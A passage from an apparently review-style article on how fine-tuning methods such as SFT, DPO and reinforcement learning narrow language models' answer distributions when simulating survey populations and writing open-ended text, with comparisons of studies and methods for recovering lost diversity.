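Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the two questions with ten-point scales. On the question about homosexuality, for example, accuracy rose from 10% to 61% with SFT and to 48% with DPO. On the four remaining questions, average accuracy was 50.4% before training, 50.0% after SFT and 52.3% after DPO. Qwen may mainly have learned which end of the scale people use for moral questions.

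The two training runs differed in more than their method. SFT used up to three passes over 100,000 examples and a higher learning rate, while DPO used one pass over 100,000 pairs. With only six test questions, the uncertainty ranges for the two Wasserstein distances overlap widely.

The accuracy reward changed almost nothing. Ziaei suggests that survey answers are too unpredictable to give this kind of training a stable direction, but that does not fully explain the failure. Ma and colleagues rewarded exact matches on American survey questions, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 51.6% on familiar questions answered by new respondents, though some of that gain may come from the SFT that preceded the reinforcement learning. Another possible cause is that Qwen 9B's sampled answers to each prompt were too alike for GRPO to learn from.

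The frequency reward raised accuracy but removed most of the remaining spread in answers, because the reward is highest for the most common answer. The model's answers about the importance of family did not vary at all within a country.

The 70B model fine-tuned with DPO on the survey was the most accurate in the study, but its Wasserstein distance (0.55) was no better than that of the Llama base model (0.52), which had never trained on this survey data. The difference between the two distances is well within the uncertainty.

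### Some countries lose much more

The 70B model's average ratio of 0.50 hides large differences between countries.

| Country | Dispersion ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 0.87 | 53.5% |
| Australia | 0.79 | 57.5% |
| United States | 0.73 | 53.1% |
| Germany | 0.71 | 56.9% |
| Netherlands | 0.70 | 58.9% |
| China | 0.60 | 53.9% |
| Brazil | 0.55 | 51.1% |
| Bangladesh | 0.33 | 62.9% |
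| Indonesia | 0.28 | 68.2% |
| Kenya | 0.25 | 51.7% |
| Ethiopia | 0.16 | 66.5% |
| Nigeria | 0.11 | 60.9% |

The model was more accurate for Nigerians than for Britons, but its answers for Nigerians had only 11% of the spread of real answers. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.40 in the five Western countries and 0.65 in the other seven.

Every post-trained model outside the Qwen family had a wider spread for the Western countries than for the others, by 0.20 to 0.43. Among the Qwen models the gap was at most 0.08, and it disappeared after SFT on the survey. Post-training therefore doesn't always produce this inequality. Ziaei suggests that the base models' training text may contain less material about the countries that lost most, but did not measure this. All the prompts were in English, although many respondents had answered in other languages, which could also affect countries differently.

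### Three reasons for a narrow set of answers

Cross-entropy training fits a model to the whole distribution of answers for each description. Ziaei attributes part of the collapse to cross-entropy training making a model converge on the average answer, but that happens when training minimises squared error.

Greedy decoding can remove the spread in answers even when a model's probabilities are exactly right. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of parents (80/15/5) and pensioners (40/45/15), a model whose probabilities match these shares has a dispersion ratio of 1 when sampled at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, it answers "every Sunday" for all the parents and "some Sundays" for all the pensioners, and the ratio is 0.75. If the pensioners split 46/39/15 instead, it answers "every Sunday" for everyone and the ratio falls to 0, although its probabilities are just as accurate.

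Sparse descriptions limit the spread of any method that gives one answer per description. Ziaei estimated this limit for an ideal model that outputs the average answer, using about 462,000 survey records. The calculation grouped people in the same country whose descriptions were identical, with ages rounded to the decade, and measured how much of the variation in answers lay between groups. The resulting ratio is

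√(Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)),

where Y is the answer and X is the description. For the original parents and pensioners, whose average answers are 1.25 and 1.75, it is 0.37. In the survey it averaged 0.31, so the descriptions explained only about a tenth of the variance. A model that sampled from the right distribution for each description would still have a ratio of 1.

The 70B model was well above this figure in the Western countries but below it in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. Ziaei concludes that in those three countries the model discarded variation that the descriptions support. The comparison doesn't establish this on its own, because greedy decoding can produce values below 0.31. For example, the pensioners who split 46/39/15 have a different average answer from the parents but the same most likely answer, so greedy decoding gives both groups the same answer.

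The remaining cause is overconfident training, and there is good evidence for it with DPO. Ziaei also sampled both survey-trained DPO models at temperatures up to 1, and the spread of their answers barely changed. The models must therefore have put nearly all their probability on one answer for most respondents.

How the study built its comparisons helps explain this. Suppose that prompts reveal nothing about the library's residents, and that each rejected answer comes from a random resident who answered differently. "Every Sunday" is then the preferred answer in 64% of its comparisons with "some Sundays". At the study's β of 0.05, the ideal DPO solution raises those 64-to-36 odds to the power of 20, which multiplies the reference model's odds by about 70,000. One pass through the data may not move the model that far, but it pushes the model in that direction.

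These comparisons can also exaggerate differences between groups. Pensioners who split 40/45/15 choose "every Sunday" much more often than "never". But if the rejected answers come from the whole town, the two answers tie, because "every Sunday" is rejected so often. This may help DPO distinguish respondents, but it misrepresents how common each answer is within a group.

The study sampled the SFT model only at temperature 0. The model's ratio of 0.68 could therefore come from greedy decoding of a well-fitted distribution or from overconfidence after repeated passes through the data. Sampling it at temperature 1 would be an easy way to find out.

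### When researchers sample the answers or read the probabilities

Kolluri and colleagues, whose method of building comparisons Ziaei adopted, found the opposite ranking on American social science experiments, with SFT ahead. Yao and colleagues' results also favoured SFT. The distances in the table can be compared only within a row.

| Study and model | How the study obtained answers | Distance after SFT | Distance after DPO |
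|---|---|---|---|
| Ziaei, Qwen 3.5 9B | Greedy decoding | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Kolluri and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Kolluri and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Yao and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, US opinions | Label probabilities | 0.122 | 0.352 |

The decoding method is a plausible reason for the disagreement. Greedy decoding discards the less common answers that SFT teaches, and it affects a DPO model less because that model has fewer such answers to begin with. The studies also differ in their models, questions and amount of training, so this remains a hypothesis.

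Kolluri and colleagues found that models predicted individuals' answers more accurately after DPO than after SFT. They scored accuracy by how close each prediction was to the person's answer on the scale. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on new experiments was 72.9% before fine-tuning, 69.5% after SFT and 74.0% after DPO.

When Llama3-8B had already been trained on the same question under other experimental conditions, DPO lost its advantage and SFT did better on both measures. SFT's accuracy was 74.2%, against 71.2% for DPO, and its distance was 0.077, against 0.208. DPO barely improved on the untrained model's distance of 0.219.

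Yao and colleagues started DPO from a model that had already been through SFT. Early in DPO training, the model's answer distribution quickly moved away from the real opinion shares, which undid much of the match that SFT had produced.

SFT does not always appear to preserve minority answers. In pilot work for *Beyond Demographics* (2024), a fine-tuned model mostly gave the most frequent opinion in its training data when the researchers did not upsample (repeat) the rarer ones. Upsampling can make rare opinions appear, but it also changes the share of each opinion that the model is trained to reproduce, so it does not by itself make the model's answers match a population's.

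### Changing the mix of opinions in the data

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled how often each answer appeared in the training data. They chose OpinionQA questions for which the most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built data sets in which the share of replies giving the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these data, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

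For each group, the main score counts the questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the group's most likely answer. This creates the same problem as greedy decoding. If 70% of the replies to every question give the Democratic answer, a model that learns the 70/30 split exactly will choose the Democratic answer every time and score 100%. Liu and colleagues call this kind of excess "amplification".

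Amplification could be at most 25 points, averaged over the unbalanced mixes that contained both opinions. On questions that the training data covered, it was about 15 points after SFT, 17 after SFT and DPO, and 9 after SFT and GRPO. A model that had learned the mix correctly could produce the SFT result.

When Liu and colleagues used the models' full answer distributions, amplification fell for every method, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. This check cannot show whether SFT exaggerated the mix, because it compares the model with the groups' real answer shares, which can be close. If the two groups split 55/45 and 45/55, a model that has learned a 70/30 mix exactly still gets the maximum score for agreement with the first group.

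Their measure of confidence gives clearer evidence. It is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. After training on an even mix of the two groups' answers, average confidence was below 0.25 for SFT, about 0.5 for SFT and GRPO, and about 0.7 for SFT and DPO. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.7 means a split of roughly 95 to 5.

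After DPO on the even mix, the models still agreed with each group on about half the questions. But they mostly gave only one group's answer to each question, so the balance across the questionnaire didn't carry over to individual questions. As in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the ideal DPO solution doesn't explain this collapse.

In a further test, Liu and colleagues used SFT to give versions of Llama-3.1-8B different starting opinions, from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix of opinions brought every version to equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on a balanced mix left the versions close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones reached equal agreement only when opposing opinions made up a clear majority of the DPO data.

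### One model for each person

Another way to simulate a population is to train a separate model for each member. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) did this for 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. They compared SFT, GRPO with a reward for matching the person's answer, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model.

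SFT followed by GRPO gave the best predictions in eight of the nine combinations of model and data set. GRPO alone did worse than SFT alone in eight of the nine, and ORPO did worse than SFT in all nine. Predictions were scored by macro-F1, which gives each answer option equal weight, so a model cannot do well just by repeating the person's most common answer. Here, reinforcement learning improved on SFT when applied after it, whereas Ziaei's accuracy reward brought no improvement when applied directly to Qwen.

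These scores measure how well each model predicts one person or party, and a few dozen cases are too few to show whether the models preserve the share of a population giving each answer. But the Swiss results show some narrowing of views. On a political map of the candidates' answers, the models of right-wing candidates moved left on average, and those of left-wing candidates moved right. In the American data, the models most often failed to recognise neutral answers. A simulated population could therefore lose both its more extreme members and its undecided ones, even with a separate model for each person.

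## Does open-ended writing narrow in the same way?

Fine-tuning usually makes a model's stories, summaries and essays less varied too, but how much variety is lost, and at which stage, depends on the task and the training data. Most studies of open-ended writing measure the diversity of a model's responses to the same prompt. This is only indirect evidence about distributional alignment, because varied responses don't necessarily match a population's, and researchers rarely know how varied people's responses would be.

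*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) provided much of the early evidence by examining SFT, reward modelling and RLHF separately. RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less diverse. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separated variety in a model's next-word predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Later studies disagreed about which stage reduces diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that attributes the loss to DPO in storytelling, to reward-based training in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning.

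### One base model, three training routes

To locate the loss, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 published versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They had trained it along three routes:

- Think: SFT on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.
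- Instruct: the same three stages, but with SFT answers from a wider range of sources and no written-out reasoning.
- RL-Zero: reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards.

Each version generated 16 responses per prompt in 15 tasks, including news summaries, stories, programming, mathematics and questions on contested topics. The table shows how much embedding-based diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

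| Route and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Think, contested topics | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| Instruct, contested topics | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | | | −7 | 93 |

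Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods but lost diversity at different stages, which suggests that the training data matter as well as the method. A likely explanation is that the two models that wrote Think's SFT answers covered a narrow range and SFT taught Olmo to stay within it, which left DPO little to remove. Instruct's more varied SFT data preserved more diversity, and DPO then removed much of it. Both models ended with about a third of the original diversity, so the data seem to have affected when diversity was lost more than how much was lost.

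The two routes differ less on open-ended writing than they do on average. On stories and contested topics, SFT caused most of the loss on both routes. Instruct's large DPO losses came mainly from news summaries, mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and predicting a program's output.

Sixteen stories from the base model contained about as much variety as 6.9 completely different stories, according to the Vendi score. The figure was 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Although Think's stories were more alike than the base model's, their wording was more varied. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think.

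The design can't cleanly separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of its diversity, so Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The second round restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which is good evidence that SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. But retraining a narrowed model may restore some variety whatever the data. The two SFT data sets also differed in subject matter and in whether they included reasoning, and the DPO data differed too. A cleaner test would start every run from the base model and change only the number of models that wrote the SFT answers.

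RL-Zero's 93% does not show that reinforcement learning preserves variety while improving writing. A language-model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the final Think and Instruct models. RL-Zero had no reward for creative writing, so it may have kept its variety on stories because training hardly changed how it wrote them. The choice of reward made some difference. Across the 15 tasks, versions trained to follow instructions kept an average of 99% of the base model's diversity, and those trained on programming kept 88%.

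The researchers also tested whether Think's answers were so similar because it wrote out its reasoning. With the reasoning suppressed, diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102 on contested topics and from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories, still far below the base model's 0.408 and 0.540. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights, not the answer format. The results for summaries of Reddit posts fit this conclusion less well, since diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. However, the judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary in only 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38%, so poor summaries may account for part of the extra variety.

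### Different preference methods from the same start

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared several preference methods, all starting from an SFT version of the older LLaMA-7B. They trained this model further with DPO, KTO, ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss) and RLHF using PPO. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws 16 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

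Every method except ORPO reduced embedding-based diversity below the SFT model's level. But the methods scored about the same on an average of this measure and two others, one based on wording and one on whether responses imply each other. Whether preference training appears to narrow writing therefore depends partly on the measure, as it did for Olmo's stories.

The study also scored factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, and whether a model that refuses a harmful request offers a constructive alternative. DPO and KTO kept their factual accuracy best on unfamiliar tasks, but their answers were often less concise than the SFT model's. PPO best balanced conciseness with offering alternatives. On one set of harmful prompts unlike those in training, the ORPO model wrongly complied with 46% at temperature 1, the KTO model with 34%, and the DPO and PPO models with about 2% each.

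ORPO therefore kept the most variety of the four trained methods but was the least safe. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT part of ORPO's loss explains its weak safety results, and it may also explain the variety. The SFT model answered 91% of the same harmful prompts, but this comparison is unfair to SFT because only the other methods' training data contained safety examples.

### Lost views or removed mistakes?

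A fall in diversity may be good if the lost responses were bad. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the loss of bad responses explains much of the apparent fall, along with a second change that diversity scores miss. Aligned models write longer responses, and one long response can contain information that a base model spreads over several short ones. A base model might answer the library question with a case for "every Sunday", then a case for "never", then a page of irrelevant code, while an aligned model always gives a balanced account of both cases. The aligned model's responses are more alike, but a reader learns more from any one of them.

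The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and on 50 broader questions asking for advice or information. On the contested questions, the chat model's responses were 11 times as long as the base model's. GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, against 2.21 for the base model's. Word overlap between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model.

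For the broader questions, GPT-4 then judged whether the chat model's response covered everything in each of five base-model responses. Base responses with content missing from the chat response tended to be unhelpful, and the chat response usually covered the helpful ones. On the contested questions, most base responses argued for yes or for no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often and did so more consistently across samples.

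Lake and colleagues accept that distributional pluralism falls, but argue that Overton pluralism rises in exchange. This exchange suits someone asking a chatbot for advice, but not a simulated survey, because the 60%, 30% and 10% shares disappear if every resident explains both sides. It can't help with creative writing either, because one long story can't replace sixteen different ones.

The evidence that only unhelpful content disappears has some weaknesses. GPT-4 may have judged responses helpful partly because they resembled a chat model's, which would make helpful responses overlap with the chat response. The base model was also given no examples of how to answer. With three worked examples in the prompt, its helpfulness on contested questions rose to 4.00 and its word overlap only to 0.23. The examples produced about 70% of the gain in helpfulness with about a third of the increase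 in overlap, which suggests that better answers don't require all of the narrowing. Length may also explain part of the difference in overlap, because longer responses tend to share more words.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the objection more directly. On six tasks where a program can check the answers, they compared diversity among all responses with diversity among correct ones. If training had only removed errors, diversity among correct responses would have stayed the same. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. Its last column is the fall in diversity among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses.

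| Task | All responses | Correct responses only | Narrowing among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| Instructions with checkable rules | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Basic programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
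| Harder programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different percentages. The largest discrepancy is for MBPP, where the text gives 38% as the share of the loss due to narrowing among correct programs. The paper's diversity scores imply that this share is 62% and that the other 38% comes from removing errors.

On these figures, the objection accounts for nearly all of the loss on HumanEval but less than half on each of the other five tasks. The HumanEval result is also the least reliable, because the base model produced a working program for only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs is based on at most 23 problems. More generally, the base model's correct responses come disproportionately from easier problems, which may allow more or fewer different solutions than the harder problems that only the trained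 model can solve.

Narrowing among correct responses does little harm to a user who needs one working solution, but it reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly. On school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The base model had more room to improve, so the loss of variety does not explain all of this difference.

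None of the six tasks involves stories or opinions, because a program can't mark those as correct. A comparable test for an opinion question would need people to discard the incoherent responses and sort the rest by position. Researchers could then check whether coherent minority positions remained.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, come closer to measuring distributions of opinion, because they track how often a model's free-form responses support, oppose or stay neutral on a topic. They wrote 550 questions based on prompts from people in 75 countries, covering 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. At many points during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers.

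Researchers trained four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two common supervised fine-tuning data sets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its responses on the topics studied were neutral. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and responses, and 67% of its responses on those topics were supportive. The models moved toward the stances in their data. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of this change happened in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15 points and barely changed the neutral share. Both data sets were built to make models follow instructions, so a developer who uses them for that purpose can change a model's opinions without meaning to.

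The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the SFT models using two standard preference data sets. SimPO needs no reference model and mostly stops changing the model once the preferred response leads by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues report minimal changes in stance, but some of the changes they measured are larger than that description suggests. On climate change, PPO raised the supportive share by 20 points and SimPO by 27, more than Alpaca had changed it on immigration. DPO's changes on the three topics they list were at most 13 points.

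They attribute the generally smaller changes to standard data sets, where the preferred and rejected responses usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style or length. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They then made two versions of the data, one in which the supportive response was always preferred and one in which it was always rejected.

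With these data, the size of the shift depended heavily on the method. When supportive responses were preferred, PPO left Llama-3-3B's supportive share on immigration unchanged, SimPO raised it by 15 points and DPO raised it by 53. When opposing responses were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the SFT model had rarely taken that position. PPO's stability depended on its KL penalty, and a smaller β allowed larger changes. These results fit Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that DPO on a balanced mix of opinions left models close to the views they had after SFT.

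The results therefore suggest that preference training, like SFT, can change a model's opinions considerably if the data contrast different opinions, but standard preference data rarely do. The study averaged stances over all the questions on a topic, so its scores can't show whether answers to any single question were balanced. It also had no survey to compare with, so a rise in neutral answers could have moved a model closer to a population's opinions or further from them.

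### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models may not restore much variety, because different models may narrow toward similar responses. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and sent 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model gave 50 responses per request at temperature 1.

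Within a single model, the average similarity between embeddings of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models from different companies shared whole phrases in a product description, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto word for word. Possible causes include shared training data and training on text from other models, but the developers don't disclose enough to test either explanation. The comparison also can't show how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning, because it doesn't follow the models from one training stage to the next.

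The researchers also had 25 people rate or compare responses to the same requests. Reward models and language-model judges matched people's judgments less closely when responses were similar in overall quality but people disagreed about which was better. Training on such a reward model could contribute to narrowing, because it may favour one of several equally good responses for reasons that many users don't share.

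A similarity score above 0.8 doesn't by itself show that two responses contain the same idea. In Jiang, Chai and colleagues' data, responses to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but responses to the same request share a subject and often a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. Jiang, Chai and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

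Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues describe two groups of responses, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. In the responses from 43 models that they shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer images. The responses were therefore more concentrated on one image than the description of two groups suggests. Time also produced some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it makes narrowing look stronger than most of the other topics would. A river is a familiar image for time among people too, but neither study collected human metaphors to measure how often people choose it.

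## Can the lost distribution be recovered without retraining from scratch?

Fine-tuning can hide a model's distribution of answers without erasing it, and the remedy depends on how much is left. If a model almost always answers "every Sunday" but still ranks the three library answers correctly, a higher temperature can bring the other two back. If it has stopped producing the other answers but can still state the town's 60/30/10 split, software can draw answers from those percentages. If it can neither rank the answers nor state the split, the missing information has to come from another model, more training or the residents themselves.

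### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature can flatten a distribution but can't reorder its answers, because odds above one stay above one when raised to the power 1/T. If a model answers 10/30/60 and the town answers 60/30/10, a higher temperature can at best move the model toward an even split, which is still a total variation distance of 0.27 from the town's distribution.

If the model still ranks the answers in the right order, raising the temperature can in principle undo the sharpening caused by preference training. With β = 0.1 and rewards that follow popularity, RLHF turns 60/30/10 into 99.95/0.05/0 by raising each share to the eleventh power and rescaling. Sampling at temperature 11 would restore 60/30/10. But providers usually cap the temperature at 1 or 2, and at 2 the split is still 98/2/0. Very high temperatures work only for short answers, because in a long reply they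 make every word more random, and the text stops making sense.

Meister and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities of three models in this way, with very different results. GPT-4's average total variation distance from human answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273. An even split scores 0.363, so GPT-4's probabilities must still have contained information about which answers people choose. Llama 3 70B improved only from 0.495 to 0.469. A high enough temperature would have brought it to about 0.363, so they apparently didn't use the best temperature by this measure.

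On the World Values Survey, Ziaei recovered almost none of the lost distribution from the two models trained with DPO. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the 70B Tulu model's answers and increased its dispersion ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The same change altered 7.1% of Qwen 9B's answers and increased its ratio from 0.62 to 0.65, but its Wasserstein-1 distance stayed at 0.73, so the extra spread brought it no closer to the real answers.

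The temperature sweep stopped at 1, and Ziaei did not read the models' token probabilities. So the less common answers could still be in the right order, with probabilities too small to show up in sampling.

### Mixing in another model

Ziaei also tried giving each simulated respondent a 5% chance of being answered by Qwen 3.5 9B without survey training instead of the 70B model. On 8,005 held-out answers, this raised the dispersion ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and reduced the Wasserstein-1 distance from 0.54 to 0.51. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's dispersion ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36 and Indonesia's from 0.29 to 0.53, but both remained far below Australia's, which rose from 0.81 to 0.90.

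A few extreme answers can raise the dispersion ratio a lot without improving the match much. Suppose one model always answers "every Sunday", and 5% of residents instead get their answer from a model that always answers "never", giving a 95/0/5 split. The dispersion ratio rises from 0 with the first model alone to 0.65, but the total variation distance from the town falls only from 0.40 to 0.35. The small improvement in Ziaei's Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore the more informative result.

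Ziaei calls Qwen an "unaligned prior", but the model had already been through general instruction tuning. The Llama base model, whose answers were more varied than people's, would have been a better test of whether mixing can restore what post-training removed.

### Asking for the percentages

Meister and colleagues told models the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the probabilities they were given. When the models instead stated the probabilities or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips, the results were much closer.

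The same pattern appeared with questions about American opinion, opinion in other countries, and which books people would read. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

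For all three models, the token probabilities scored worse than an even split (0.363) and the stated percentages scored better. The gap between the first two columns is partly noise from drawing only 30 answers.

The stated percentages were still poor forecasts. On the American opinion and book questions, GPT-4's average error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowdworkers who guessed how each group had answered. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on such guesses. The models also relied on stereotypes. When they answered as Democrats, they said "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Adding five similar questions with their real answer shares to the prompt greatly reduced this error.

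To simulate individuals, a researcher can ask the model for percentages and use ordinary software to draw answers from them. Ziaei tested this with GPT-4o on 2,130 World Values Survey answers, and also tried telling the model to answer as a randomly drawn person instead of a typical one.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 | Dispersion ratio | Ratio, Western countries | Ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
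| Ordinary | 51.2% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Randomly drawn person | 45.2% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Percentages, then a draw | 39.5% | 0.57 | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.35 |

Drawing answers from the stated percentages gave the closest distributions and removed the gap between Western and other countries, but it made the answers too varied. The ratio rose from 0 to 1.02 on domestic violence, where GPT-4o had given every respondent the same answer, and from 0 to 2.02 on the importance of family, where most people agree. Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable when a model gives less common answers. Ziaei did not run this test on the models trained on the survey, so it is unknown whether they could still describe the answers they had stopped giving.

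### What stated percentages measure

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues object that stated percentages measure a model's knowledge of people, not how the model itself answers. On the World Values Survey, three models' stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and their token probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80. The two methods' most likely answers were about equally close to the most common human answer, but the stated percentages scored higher because they were spread more evenly across the answers.

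A flat guess can also score well by luck. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly, so a flat distribution matches them well.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight chosen so that the average's most likely answer usually matches the model's own. Across six models and three data sets, the two distributions had the same most likely answer on 71.6% of questions. Averaging raised this agreement to 95.6%, but also raised the total variation distance from human answers from 0.288 to 0.338.

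The library example shows why the match gets worse. If a model correctly states the town's distribution as 60/30/10 but its own probabilities are 5/95/0, "Some Sundays" comes first in the average only when the model's own probabilities get more than a quarter of the weight. At exactly a quarter, the average is 46/46/8, at a distance of 0.16 from the town's distribution.

The objection holds when checking what a deployed chatbot will say, because accurate stated percentages don't show that its answers are balanced. It matters much less when simulating a town, because the researcher can sample from the stated percentages directly. Averaging in the model's own probabilities usually makes the simulation worse.

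### Asking for several responses at once

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to open-ended text with verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, but that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is varied. A plain request for five jokes should also produce variety, but it would weight each joke equally. Asking for probabilities is meant to recover how common each joke was in the base model's output.

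The test used models from several companies, with 30 responses to each prompt. The table shows embedding-based diversity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling roughly doubled the diversity of poems and jokes, but 59% to 89% of the gain in each case came from asking for five responses at once. Human judges saw a clearer benefit from also asking for probabilities when the model wrote stories. On a four-point scale, they rated the difference between pairs of stories 2.74 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.76 when it listed several, and 3.06 when it also gave probabilities.

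In one comparison, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and their writing quality fell less.

A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when the model was also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Asking for probabilities may therefore add little when the aim is just to list the possible answers.

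Matching a population also requires the right frequencies. The best evidence that verbalized sampling helps with this comes from simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to a charity. The method made the distribution of the models' donation amounts more like that of real participants. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations of this kind.

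### Taking the other side on request

A narrow default matters less if the model can still argue for another view when asked. A researcher who knows what share of residents gave each answer about the library could then prompt 10% of the simulated residents to defend "never". Dierking and colleagues tested whether one-sided training preserves this ability.

They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. A model counted as steerable on a question only if, when told which view to take, it chose the matching option for both sides.

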